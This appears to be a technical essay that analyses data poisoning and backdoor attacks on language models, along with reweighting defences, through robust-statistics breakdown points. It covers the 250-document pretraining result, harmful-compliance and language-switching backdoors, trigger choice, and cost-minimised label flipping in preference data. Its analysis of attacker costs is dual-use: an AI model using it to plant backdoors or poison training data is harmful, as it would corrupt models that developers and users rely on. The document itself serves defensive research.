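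Backdoors are the clearest case, because the attacker wants one behavior to change and the rest to stay the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all that did not. It also behaved properly on 93% of requests with a similar-looking false trigger. For compliance with triggered requests, m* is therefore at most 100 at any limit up to 95%, even though the same 100 examples left compliance with ordinary harmful requests at zero.

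The choice of τ matters more when the score changes gradually than when it jumps. Davies and Gather showed this in their rejoinder by changing points one at a time in samples of 20. In one sample, a rank correlation rose from −0.33 to 0.28 after three changes, 0.88 after nine and 1 after fourteen, and they declined to call this breakdown. In another, the median stayed near zero for nine changes and then jumped to about 100 on the tenth. When a score jumps like this, almost any τ gives the same breakdown point. The score for Kim and Lee's rare-token backdoor seems to behave more like the correlation, so its breakdown point means little unless we also state τ.

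### 250 documents in pretraining

Contamination is usually quoted as a percentage, which makes sense for the median because its breakdown point is about one half at every sample size. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published the largest test so far of whether a percentage is also the right unit for language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

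Souly and colleagues planted a denial-of-service backdoor, which should make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, every model ended training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed.

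In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In the 600-million-parameter model they made up 0.0035%, a share about 22 times as large, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both. The attack also began to work at similar stages of training, especially with 500 documents.

These runs rule out a threshold that is a fixed percentage of the training data. The 600-million-parameter model needed more than 100 poisoned documents when trained on 6 billion tokens, half the usual amount. If the threshold grew in proportion to the data, the same model would need more than 400 at 24 billion tokens, but 250 were enough. The threshold could still grow more slowly than the data. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have more than doubled between the smallest run and the largest without being detected.

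In experiments that took less compute, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5% over the same number of steps. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far, whatever the share.

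The one exception matters for weighting. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, which would mean that several poisoned examples in one step are partly wasted, but they left this for further study.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues planted a harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Here too, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to the backdoor. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The reason for this difference is unclear because the service's training settings are not public.

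They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues then fitted formulas to the success rates. For this last experiment, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of size N, they obtained

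success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^β).

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives 32 poisoned examples at N = 1,000 and 37 at N = 100,000. The number needed grows roughly as log log N. These estimates are too low, since the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues also warn that a different choice of permitted operations could have produced a different formula, so I would trust this one only as a sign that growth is slow.

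The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only while the rest of the training recipe stays the same. With 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also matters, and the attack worked best when the poisoned ones were spread evenly through training. When they all came first in Llama's training, the attack mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

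The kind of clean data is probably just as important. In the harmful-compliance runs, the harmless instructions grew from 1,000 to 100,000, while the refusals stayed equal in number to the poisoned examples. Harmless instructions have little to do with harmful requests and may barely oppose the backdoor. Data aimed at the planted behavior can weaken it much more. Souly and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, and a hundred such examples brought the success rate below 30%. The Llama runs where the poison came first needed about 100,000 ordinary examples to bring the success rate close to zero.

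The runs with increasing amounts of clean data all used backdoors, which a model can learn without unlearning anything else, so they don't show which unit is right for harmful fine-tuning without a trigger. In that case, a clean refusal directly contradicts a poisoned answer to the same kind of question, so the balance between the two could well matter.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

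Much of the result follows from the fact that each poisoned example enters only one step of a single epoch. Under plain gradient descent with batch size |B| and learning rate η, the m poisoned examples together move the parameters by

−(η/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ_i, summed over the poisoned examples,

and n does not appear. Extra clean examples help only if they push the parameters back or change the gradients that the poisoned examples produce later. Adam's rescaling complicates the sum without bringing back the division by n.

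If the trainer instead fixes the number of steps S, and those steps cover only part of the dataset, the model trains on about S·|B|·ε poisoned examples, so for a given S the amount of poison depends on the share ε. Over several epochs, the model trains on each poisoned example several times. The relevant quantity is therefore closer to the number of exposures than to m or ε, though it's not clear that training on one example 20 times has as much effect as training on 20 different ones.

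If m* is constant, the breakdown fraction m*/(n + m*) tends to zero as the number of clean examples, n, grows. With m* = 90, it is 8.3% for 1,000 clean examples, 0.9% for 10,000, 0.09% for 100,000 and 0.009% for a million. The fraction would still tend to zero if m* grew as slowly as log log n, which also becomes negligible relative to n.

The sample mean also has a constant breakdown count, which is 1 at every sample size, whereas the median's count grows with the sample size. Undefended fine-tuning resembles the mean, but with a larger constant count, at least for these backdoors. A reweighting defense that raised m* from 90 to 900 would be useful, but its breakdown fraction would still approach zero as the dataset grew. To match the median in this respect, a defense would have to make m* grow in proportion to n.

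### Thresholds quoted as percentages

Other researchers report thresholds of 10% or more, which look far more reassuring than 250 documents among billions of tokens, but we need the dataset sizes to compare them. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) also found a threshold near 250 in *Subliminal Corruption*. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, a small, old model, to be sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users' false statements. They then had this copy generate sequences of random-looking numbers and trained a well-behaved copy on them.

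| Experiment | Dataset size | Poisoned examples | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 | 50–90 | 5–9% | Over 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 100,000 | 50–90 | 0.05–0.09% | Over 80% success |
| Vir and Bhatnagar, GPT-2 | 250 | 250 | 100% | About 94% sycophantic |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6,000 | 600–1,500 | 10–25% | Contradictory accounts |
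| Kim and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 52,000 | 5,200 | 10% | 12–70% success, depending on the trigger |

*Subliminal Corruption* and the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues both report a threshold of 250, partly because they tested the same small values. Vir and Bhatnagar tested 100, 250 and 500 examples, then larger numbers up to 8,000. Souly and colleagues also started with 100, 250 and 500, so each threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The amounts of text were also very different, since the 250 pretraining documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 sequences of 20 numbers contain only 5,000 numbers.

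The GPT-2 experiment also had no clean examples in the final dataset, so the contamination fraction was 100% in every run and can't explain why the sycophancy rate jumped by more than 50 percentage points at 250 examples. The number of examples could explain the jump, but the experiment doesn't show whether that number would stay the same if the trainer added clean data. Vir and Bhatnagar set their own limit, a sycophancy rate 5% above the original model's, and call the change a sharp phase transition. They took no measurements between 100 and 250 examples, so the rise could have been steep but gradual.

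Truthfulness, helpfulness and several other scores got progressively worse, especially beyond 500 examples, while sycophancy stayed within about ten points of its new level. Reasoning scores fell by about 25%, but they also did so in control models trained on numbers from the original GPT-2, so that loss can't be attributed to the poison.

The figure of 10–25% from Ouyang and colleagues is hard to use because they describe its effect in three different ways. In the abstract, they say that this much incorrect data dramatically degrades competence but not moral alignment. In the results, they call the effect on both insignificant, and in the discussion they report a steep drop in both. Their graphs also use the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, as the point for 100% correct data, so some of the apparent damage at 10% incorrect data may come from fine-tuning itself. They report more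 consistently that models recover once at least half the data is correct, but every dataset had 6,000 examples, so the threshold could equally be 3,000 correct examples.

Kim and Lee's results are the strongest evidence against using a single value for m*. They used 52,000 examples, well within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, and trained for three epochs instead of one. Yet 5,200 poisoned examples with the rare-token trigger achieved a success rate of only 12.8%, whereas 50 to 90 had been enough for more than 80% in GPT-3.5-turbo. So m* can differ by a factor of more than 50 between recipes. This doesn't contradict the finding that m* barely changes with n, because Kim and Lee kept n fixed.

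Qwen3-8B was much harder to poison with the rare token than Llama2-7B, and the learning rate is one likely reason. Kim and Lee used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Qwen, a tenth of the rate in the Llama runs, but a sixteenfold cut in GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed only 4.5 times. They point to pretraining, which used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-8B and 2 trillion for Llama2-7B. Pretraining can't explain why Qwen learned the fixed-sentence trigger five times as well as the rare token from the same number of examples. Kim and Lee attribute that to how noticeable each trigger is. If they are right, an attacker can lower m* a great deal by choosing a more conspicuous trigger.

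## Weights based on training loss

Training already computes each example's loss, so weighting examples by loss requires the least extra computation. Statisticians have long given less weight to badly fitting examples in regression, where an example's loss depends on its residual, the difference between its actual and predicted outputs.

### Weights on residuals

In linear regression, each example has an input vector x_i of p numbers and an output y_i, and the model predicts x_i·θ. Least squares chooses θ to minimize the sum of the squared residuals r_i = y_i − x_i·θ. An M-estimator minimizes Σ ρ(r_i) instead, where ρ usually grows more slowly than the square. At the minimum,

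Σ ρ′(r_i) x_i = 0, or equivalently Σ w_i r_i x_i = 0 with w_i = ρ′(r_i)/r_i.

The second form is weighted least squares, so a program can alternate between computing weights from the residuals and refitting with those weights. Huber's usual choice of ρ gives weight 1 to residuals of up to about 1.5 standard deviations and weight 1.5/|r| to larger ones, so a residual of 15 standard deviations gets a weight of 0.1.

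Huber showed that rules like this have a breakdown point of 1/2 when they estimate a single number, but in regression one bad example can break them. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, attributes this to leverage points, which are examples with extreme inputs. The rule limits ρ′(r_i), but an example's pull on θ is ρ′(r_i) times x_i, and nothing limits x_i.

Huber's rule can give a bad example more weight than the clean ones. Suppose a dataset has 99 clean examples with x = 1 and y = 1, so that the correct slope is 1, and one bad example with x = 1,000 and y = 16,000. At the correct slope, the bad example has a residual of 15,000. But Huber's rule settles at a slope just under 16, where each clean example has a residual of about −15 and a weight of 0.1, while the bad example has a residual of 0.15 and full weight.

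The breakdown point in this example is zero only because the attacker can make x arbitrarily large. If x can be at most L times the clean value, the breakdown point is 1/(1 + L), which is 1/2 for L = 1 and 1/6 for L = 5. A language model's vocabulary and context length limit its inputs, and many trainers also limit the norm of each gradient, so the result of zero doesn't directly apply to language models. But an attacker who finds examples with five times the usual influence on training could still do a lot of damage.

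Statisticians also tried reducing the weight of examples with unusual inputs. According to Rousseeuw, the estimators of this kind in use at the time had a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of input features. This limit is 33% for two features but only 0.02% for 4,096, a typical number in the last layer of a language model.

A defender also can't simply fit all the data and then delete the points that fit badly. Rousseeuw simulated 30 good points around a line with slope 1 and added a cluster of 20 bad points off to one side. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and the largest residuals belonged to good points. Huber's estimator and two that also weight the inputs gave almost the same line as least squares. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes this as a general problem called masking, in which the most harmful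 outliers, especially in groups, can pull the fit so far toward themselves that their residuals are small.

Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares avoids masking by choosing the fit and the examples together. It adds up the h smallest squared residuals for each candidate θ and picks the θ with the smallest total. With h = 75 in the example above, a slope of 1 has a total of zero. A slope of 16 fits the bad example perfectly, but the other 74 residuals are 15 each, so the total is 16,650.

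The breakdown point is highest when h is slightly more than half of the examples, where it equals (⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1)/n. For 1,000 examples and ten inputs, this is 49.6%. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) notes that no regression-equivariant estimator can do better, which is the regression version of the ceiling of one half. A larger h uses more of the clean data but tolerates less poison. With h = 750, for example, the estimator can withstand 250 bad examples of the 1,000.

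This breakdown point applies to the exact minimum. For n = 1,000 and h = 750, finding that minimum by brute force would mean comparing more than 10²⁴² subsets, so in practice programs search for a good subset without a guarantee that it is the best.

### Trimmed loss for other models

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, extended trimming to any model with a loss for each example. The trainer chooses α, the share of examples to keep, and then proceeds as follows:

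1. Train on all the examples, or start from an existing model.
2. Compute the loss of every example under the current model.
3. Keep the αn examples with the lowest loss.
4. Train on those examples only, then return to step 2.

Each round ranks the whole dataset again, so an example that the trainer dropped in one round can return in the next.

Shen and Sanghavi proved a guarantee for linear regression on fixed features. The attacker may change the outputs of bad examples in any way, but not their inputs. The trainer must keep a smaller share of the examples than the share that is clean, and every large enough subset of the inputs must vary enough to determine θ. With d features, the number of examples must be at least of order d log d. Under these conditions, the error in θ after each round is at most half the previous error plus a term proportional to the noise in the clean outputs. That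 term doesn't vanish with more data. The theorem also requires the clean share to exceed an unspecified constant, so it shows that the method tolerates some poison but doesn't give a breakdown point.

Fine-tuning breaks two of these conditions. First, a backdoor trigger changes the input. Second, LoRA changes the model's internal features during training, whereas Shen and Sanghavi's linear model corresponds to a neural network with every layer frozen except the last.

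A second theorem in the same paper covers data from several linear rules mixed together, which is closer to poison that teaches a consistent behavior. The algorithm then approaches whichever rule the starting model is close enough to, clean or poisoned, if α is smaller than that rule's share of the data. This could favor a defender who starts from a safety-trained model, which is already close to refusing. The defender may lose some of that advantage if the trainer first fits all the data, as step 1 allows.

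For neural networks, Shen and Sanghavi present experiments but no proof, and they changed the procedure. A large network can eventually fit every example, and its losses then no longer separate good examples from bad ones, so they stopped training early in the first few rounds. They also restarted from random parameters in each round to avoid getting stuck in a bad solution. For fine-tuning, this would presumably mean returning to the original model.

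Shen and Sanghavi tested trimming on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, ordinary training reached 62% accuracy, trimming reached 81%, and training on only the clean examples reached 90%. With 70% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, the figures were 50%, 65% and 86%. Trimming can still help when most of the data is bad because random errors don't form a consistent pattern for the model to learn. In both tests, they set α five percentage points below the true clean share, but a real defender would have to estimate that share.

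### Whether poisoned examples have high loss

Shen and Sanghavi also tested a backdoor attack. They added a small watermark to 250 images, about 0.5% of the dataset, and gave them all the same wrong label. Dropping the 2% of images with the highest loss reduced the attack success rate from 96–98% to about 1% or less. The defense worked because the network learned the clean images first, and it performed poorly without early stopping.

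Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the opposite order. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks, and in every case the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This makes sense because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A defender who drops high-loss examples would remove clean data and keep the poison.

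Li and colleagues point out that Shen and Sanghavi tested only BadNets, a simple type of attack. That can't fully explain the difference, because BadNets was also one of the six attacks whose loss fell to almost zero. The amount of poison seems a more likely reason. Li and colleagues used about 5,000 poisoned images, 20 times as many as Shen and Sanghavi, and found that the loss on poisoned examples falls faster when they make up a larger share of the data. If the amount of poison is the reason, a filter that drops high-loss examples may work against a small attack but make a larger one worse. In the earlier formula for weighted contamination, r would start below 1 and rise above 1 as ε increases.

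The assumption that poisoned examples have high loss is better justified for harmful answers without a trigger, at least before fine-tuning, because safety training has made such answers improbable. But averaging over tokens can hide much of the effect. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens. The model gives each of the first five a probability of 0.001, because it would normally begin a refusal there, and each of the rest a probability of 0.5. The average loss is 0.85, compared with 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. A harmless answer in an unusual style could easily have a higher loss.

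Fine-tuning on some harmful answers will also make the others more likely, so their loss falls. A defender can avoid this by computing all the losses once, with the original model, and never updating the weights. The rest of the dataset then can't affect an example's weight, so masking is impossible and r no longer depends on ε. The disadvantage is that a useful new task may also have high loss under the original model, and the defender would lose much of the data they wanted to train on. (The Bayesian Data Scheduler, the defense in Hu and colleagues' 2025 paper, also bases its weights on losses but relies on trusted data.)

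Scoring examples one at a time also can't account for how they interact. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the planted behavior should depend on. The clean examples show that it depends on the trigger, because they share the other features but lack both the trigger and the behavior. Clean data can therefore sometimes lower the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

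### Dropping the wrong end

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and the defender drops the 250 with the highest loss. The result depends on how many of those 250 are poisoned:

| Poisoned examples among the 250 dropped | Poisoned examples left among 750 | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 13.3% |
| 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 0 | 200 | 26.7% |

If the poison is easy to learn and all 250 dropped examples are clean, contamination rises from 20% to 26.7%. The filter has removed 31% of the clean data and none of the poison, so r is 1/0.69, or about 1.45. Dropping 250 examples at random would have been better, because it would remove about 50 poisoned examples and leave contamination at about 20%. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the next model trains on a higher share of poison and will probably fit it even better.

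Dropping low-loss examples instead misses poison that consists of harmful answers with high loss. An attacker could also plant both low-loss and high-loss poison, so that a filter that drops examples from only one end of the loss ranking misses the poison at the other.

A loss cutoff misclassifies some examples even if the defender knows that the poison has low loss. Li and colleagues note that some backdoor examples keep a high loss, and that 50 or 100 of them are enough for some attacks to succeed. Many clean examples also reach a low loss later in training. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that no fixed threshold separates poisoned from clean examples, although most of the lowest-loss examples are poisoned. Its defense trains a model on these lowest-loss examples to strengthen the backdoor, then uses that model to identify the remaining poison.

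Li and colleagues' own method also needs only a few correctly identified examples. For the first 20 epochs, whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, they reverse the sign of its gradient to push the loss back up. Backdoor examples still fall below 0.5 because the network learns them so quickly. They then take the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and train the network to get them wrong, while continuing to train normally on the rest. That 1% in effect has negative weight, so the method goes beyond reweighting as defined here.

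Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, most or all of them at 10% contamination, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to 8%. Li and colleagues then raised the contamination for four of the attacks:

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Trojan | 4% | 16% | 29% |
| Blend | 16% | 27% | 62% |
| Dynamic | 18% | 26% | 69% |

With a limit of 50% on the attack success rate, the defense breaks down between 50% and 70% contamination for the Blend and Dynamic attacks and does not break down in this range for the other two. With a limit of 20%, it breaks down between 10% and 50% contamination for Blend and Dynamic. A tolerance above one half doesn't contradict the classical ceiling, because the defense relies on the poisoned images being unusually easy to learn, which distinguishes them from an alternative clean dataset. All of this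 evidence comes from image classifiers trained from scratch, so it's uncertain how well it applies to fine-tuned language models.

Whether trimming can tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows depends on the errors in the ranking. With a perfect ranking, trimming could remove up to (1 − α)n poisoned examples, which grows with the dataset. But if the filter always misses 10% of the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeds once a fixed number remain, the attacker needs to insert only ten times that number at any dataset size.

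### Preference pairs with flipped labels

Many developers also train on preferences. Each example is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one, and an attacker who works as an annotator can poison it by flipping the label. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on these pairs directly. Its loss for a pair with preferred answer a and rejected answer b is

ℓ(a, b) = −log σ(βh),

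where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), β is a constant, and h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of a relative to that of b. The gradient has a factor σ(−βh), which acts as a built-in weight. This is close to 0 for pairs that the model already ranks as labeled and close to 1 for pairs that it strongly ranks the other way. As the model learns the true preferences, the flipped pairs therefore get most of the weight.

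Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flips that happen at random with a known probability ε below 1/2. They replace the loss with

[(1 − ε) ℓ(a, b) − ε ℓ(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.4, this is 3ℓ(a, b) − 2ℓ(b, a). A pair whose correct order is (a, b) keeps that order 60% of the time and is reversed 40%. On average, ℓ(a, b) gets a coefficient of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and ℓ(b, a) gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. The expected loss therefore equals the loss on clean labels.

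The correction adds the same constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to every pair's built-in weight, without identifying which pairs are flipped. At a flip rate of ε = 0.4, the constant is 2. Once the model's preference probability for the better answer is close to 1, correctly labeled pairs have a weight of about 2 and flipped pairs about 3. Correct pairs make up 60% of the data and flipped pairs 40%, so their opposing gradients cancel (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3) and the model stays there. With plain DPO, the gradients cancel when that probability is only 0.6.

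Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for a model with d parameters and fixed features. The price of random flips is therefore a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε):

| Flip rate ε | Error factor | Data needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times |
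| 49% | 50 | 2,500 times |

The factor is infinite at 1/2, because every label is then as likely to be wrong as right, and no amount of data helps. For a general neural network, the bound also has a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preferences flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment classifier score was 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.99 for the corrected version, the same as for DPO on clean data. They assume that the trainer knows the flip rate ε, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation otherwise.

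The cancellation works only if every pair has the same chance of being flipped. Suppose that 5% of the pairs concern harmful requests, and an attacker flips all of those and no others. A trainer who knows the overall flip rate sets ε = 0.05, but no correctly labeled harmful pairs remain to cancel the flipped ones. The correction adds 0.056 to the weight of each pair, so it pushes the model toward the harmful answers slightly harder than plain DPO would. The guarantee covers random flip rates approaching 50%, but it gives no protection against this targeted attack on 5% of the pairs.

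### Flips chosen by an attacker

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out the minimum number of label flips an attacker needs in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They study a reward model, which scores answers to guide the language model's training. In the simplest case, the score is a linear function of fixed features. For N pairs of answers and k features, let Φ be the k × N matrix whose columns are the differences between the two answers' features, and let η be the vector of probabilities that each pair's label favors the first answer. The best-fitting reward model depends on η only through the product Φη.

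An attacker can therefore replace one set of flips by any other with the same product. If η₀ describes the honest labels and η₁ a set of labels that produces the desired reward model, the cheapest attack changes the labels by the ζ that solves

minimize Σ |ζ_i| subject to Φζ = Φ(η₁ − η₀),

with all probabilities staying between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

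With a single feature, an attacker who has to shift the product by 100 needs about 100 flips if an average pair shifts it by 1, but only 20 if they can choose pairs that shift it by 5 each. Such pairs are the counterpart of leverage points in regression. Kusaka and colleagues find that the attack takes more flips when there are more features to match, and that having more pairs to choose from gives the attacker more room to reduce the number of flips. In simulations, they could reduce it once N was more than about 5k.

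They also derive a lower bound on the total change the attacker needs to make. If v is the projection of η₁ − η₀ onto the row space of Φ, the bound is Σv_i² / max|v_i|. In their simulations, the actual minimum was within a factor of about three or four of this bound. The bound depends on the target, so there is no single percentage of flips that the reward model can withstand.

The savings on real language models were smaller. Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, their method used 20–30% fewer flips, but its effect was weaker. With about 3.5% of the labels flipped, Llama-2-7B's answers became 87% longer, compared with 108% under the original attack. For the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the increase fell from 55% to 27%. The theory assumes fixed features and perfect optimization, whereas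 these experiments trained the whole model with DPO, which may explain part of the drop.

An attacker who can add pairs has more freedom, because they also choose the answers. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of added pairs needed to impose a chosen behavior. For DPO, the upper bound grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. The lower bound is a constant minus the number of clean pairs, so for a large dataset it is negative and rules nothing out. The bounds therefore leave open whether the number needed grows with the dataset.

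## Weights based on unusual gradients and representations

Two examples with the same loss can push a model in opposite directions. An example's gradient contains both the direction and the strength of the push, so it gives a defender more information than the loss does. Each training step follows the average of the examples' gradients, so a defender who could recover the average of the clean gradients alone would remove the poison's effect on that step. Statisticians call estimating an average from partly corrupted data robust mean estimation.

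### Recovering the mean of contaminated vectors

Suppose the clean vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. An attacker replaces a share ε of them with vectors that have the same spread but lie around a point at distance δ from the clean mean, in some direction v. The average moves by εδ. The poisoned group is then (1 − ε)δ from the new average and the clean group is εδ from it on the other side, so the variance along v becomes

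1 + ε(1 − ε)²δ² + (1 − ε)ε²δ² = 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ².

The attacker can't move the average far in a direction v without raising the variance along v. The defender doesn't need to know v, because standard software can compute the direction in which the data varies most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe this as the idea behind the first efficient methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

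A filter that looks only at distances would miss such an attack. In 4,096 dimensions, a clean vector typically lies about √4,096 = 64 from the mean. If the attacker puts 5% of the vectors at distance 64, all in the direction v, none of them is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 3.2 and raise the variance along v from 1 to nearly 200.

Smaller shifts can stay hidden. If the defender accepts an added variance of up to λ, the attacker can set ε(1 − ε)δ² = λ. Solving for δ and multiplying by ε gives a shift of

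εδ = √(λε/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.05 and λ = 1, the poisoned vectors lie 4.6 standard deviations out and move the average by about 0.23 standard deviations. The defender could lower λ, but clean data may also contain a similar group, such as a 5% minority of honest examples in another language. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if all we know about the clean data is that its variance is at most σ² in every direction, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than σ√ε. If the clean data is known to be normal, the limit is of order ε.

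This unavoidable error, called the error floor, exists at every ε, even far below the breakdown point, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. In *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) studied methods that search for weights that make the largest variance as small as possible. They gave two bounds on how many times larger than the minimum the resulting largest variance can be. One applies to any search that stops at weights no small change can improve, and the other to a filter with a carefully chosen start and step size.

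| ε | Shift hidden under λ = 1 | Variance factor, any such search | Variance factor, careful filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 49 | 8.8 |
| 40% | 0.82 | no bound | 30 |
| 49% | 0.98 | no bound | 2,550 |

The first bound becomes infinite at ε = 1/3. These methods may delete up to a share ε of the data. If they delete that much and all of it is clean, the remaining clean and poisoned vectors make up 1 − 2ε and ε of the original data, which are equal at ε = 1/3. The careful filter has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible for any translation-equivariant estimator. According to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), though, the earlier filters that reach 1/2 don't have the best possible error as ε approaches 1/2.

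Some of these filters are reweighting defenses in the strict sense. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, start with equal weights and repeat four steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance, and find the direction v of largest variance.
2. Give each vector a score τ_i, its squared distance from the mean along v.
3. Multiply its weight by 1 − τ_i/(2ρ), where ρ is at least as large as the highest score.
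4. Adjust the weights so that they add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n).

The program returns the weights from the round with the smallest top variance. The cap in step 4 limits the poisoned vectors to ε/(1 − ε) of the total weight, or 5.3% at ε = 5%. This limit is slightly higher than their share before weighting, so the guarantee comes from the small remaining variance rather than from a reduction in the poison's share. When the variance is small in every direction, the remaining poison can't shift the weighted mean far in any of them.

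### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied this kind of filter to the gradients of a trained model. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train on the current examples until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the final parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v in which these centered gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its centered gradient's component along v.
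5. If the total score is below a set limit, stop and return the model.
6. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

With a random cutoff, an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. If poisoned examples account for more than half of the total score, the filter removes more poisoned examples than clean ones on average. In practice, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a few rounds.

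SEVER's guarantee allows replacement contamination but requires two conditions at every parameter setting the model might reach. The variance of the clean gradients must be at most σ² in every direction, and their average must be within σ√ε of the true average over the clean distribution. Then, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns parameters where the gradient of the true clean loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error left by training. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters d, but the amount of data that is enough to ensure the two conditions does. With σ = 1, and ignoring logarithms and constants, about d/ε examples are enough. For the 98,304 numbers in a rank-4 LoRA update to one GPT-3 attention matrix, that would be about 2 million examples at ε = 5%.

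When the loss is convex, a small gradient means the loss is close to its minimum. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the theorem guarantees only a point where training on clean data would nearly stall. A backdoored model could be at such a point. It behaves normally on clean inputs, so its clean loss and the gradient of that loss may be almost the same as an unpoisoned model's.

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in 100,000. With 50, ε is 0.05%, so the poisoned gradients could lie 45 standard deviations from the clean mean and still add only 1 to the variance. They would shift the average gradient by 0.022 standard deviations, which is a very small error by the standards of robust statistics. But a small shift can build up over many training steps if the clean examples barely counteract it.

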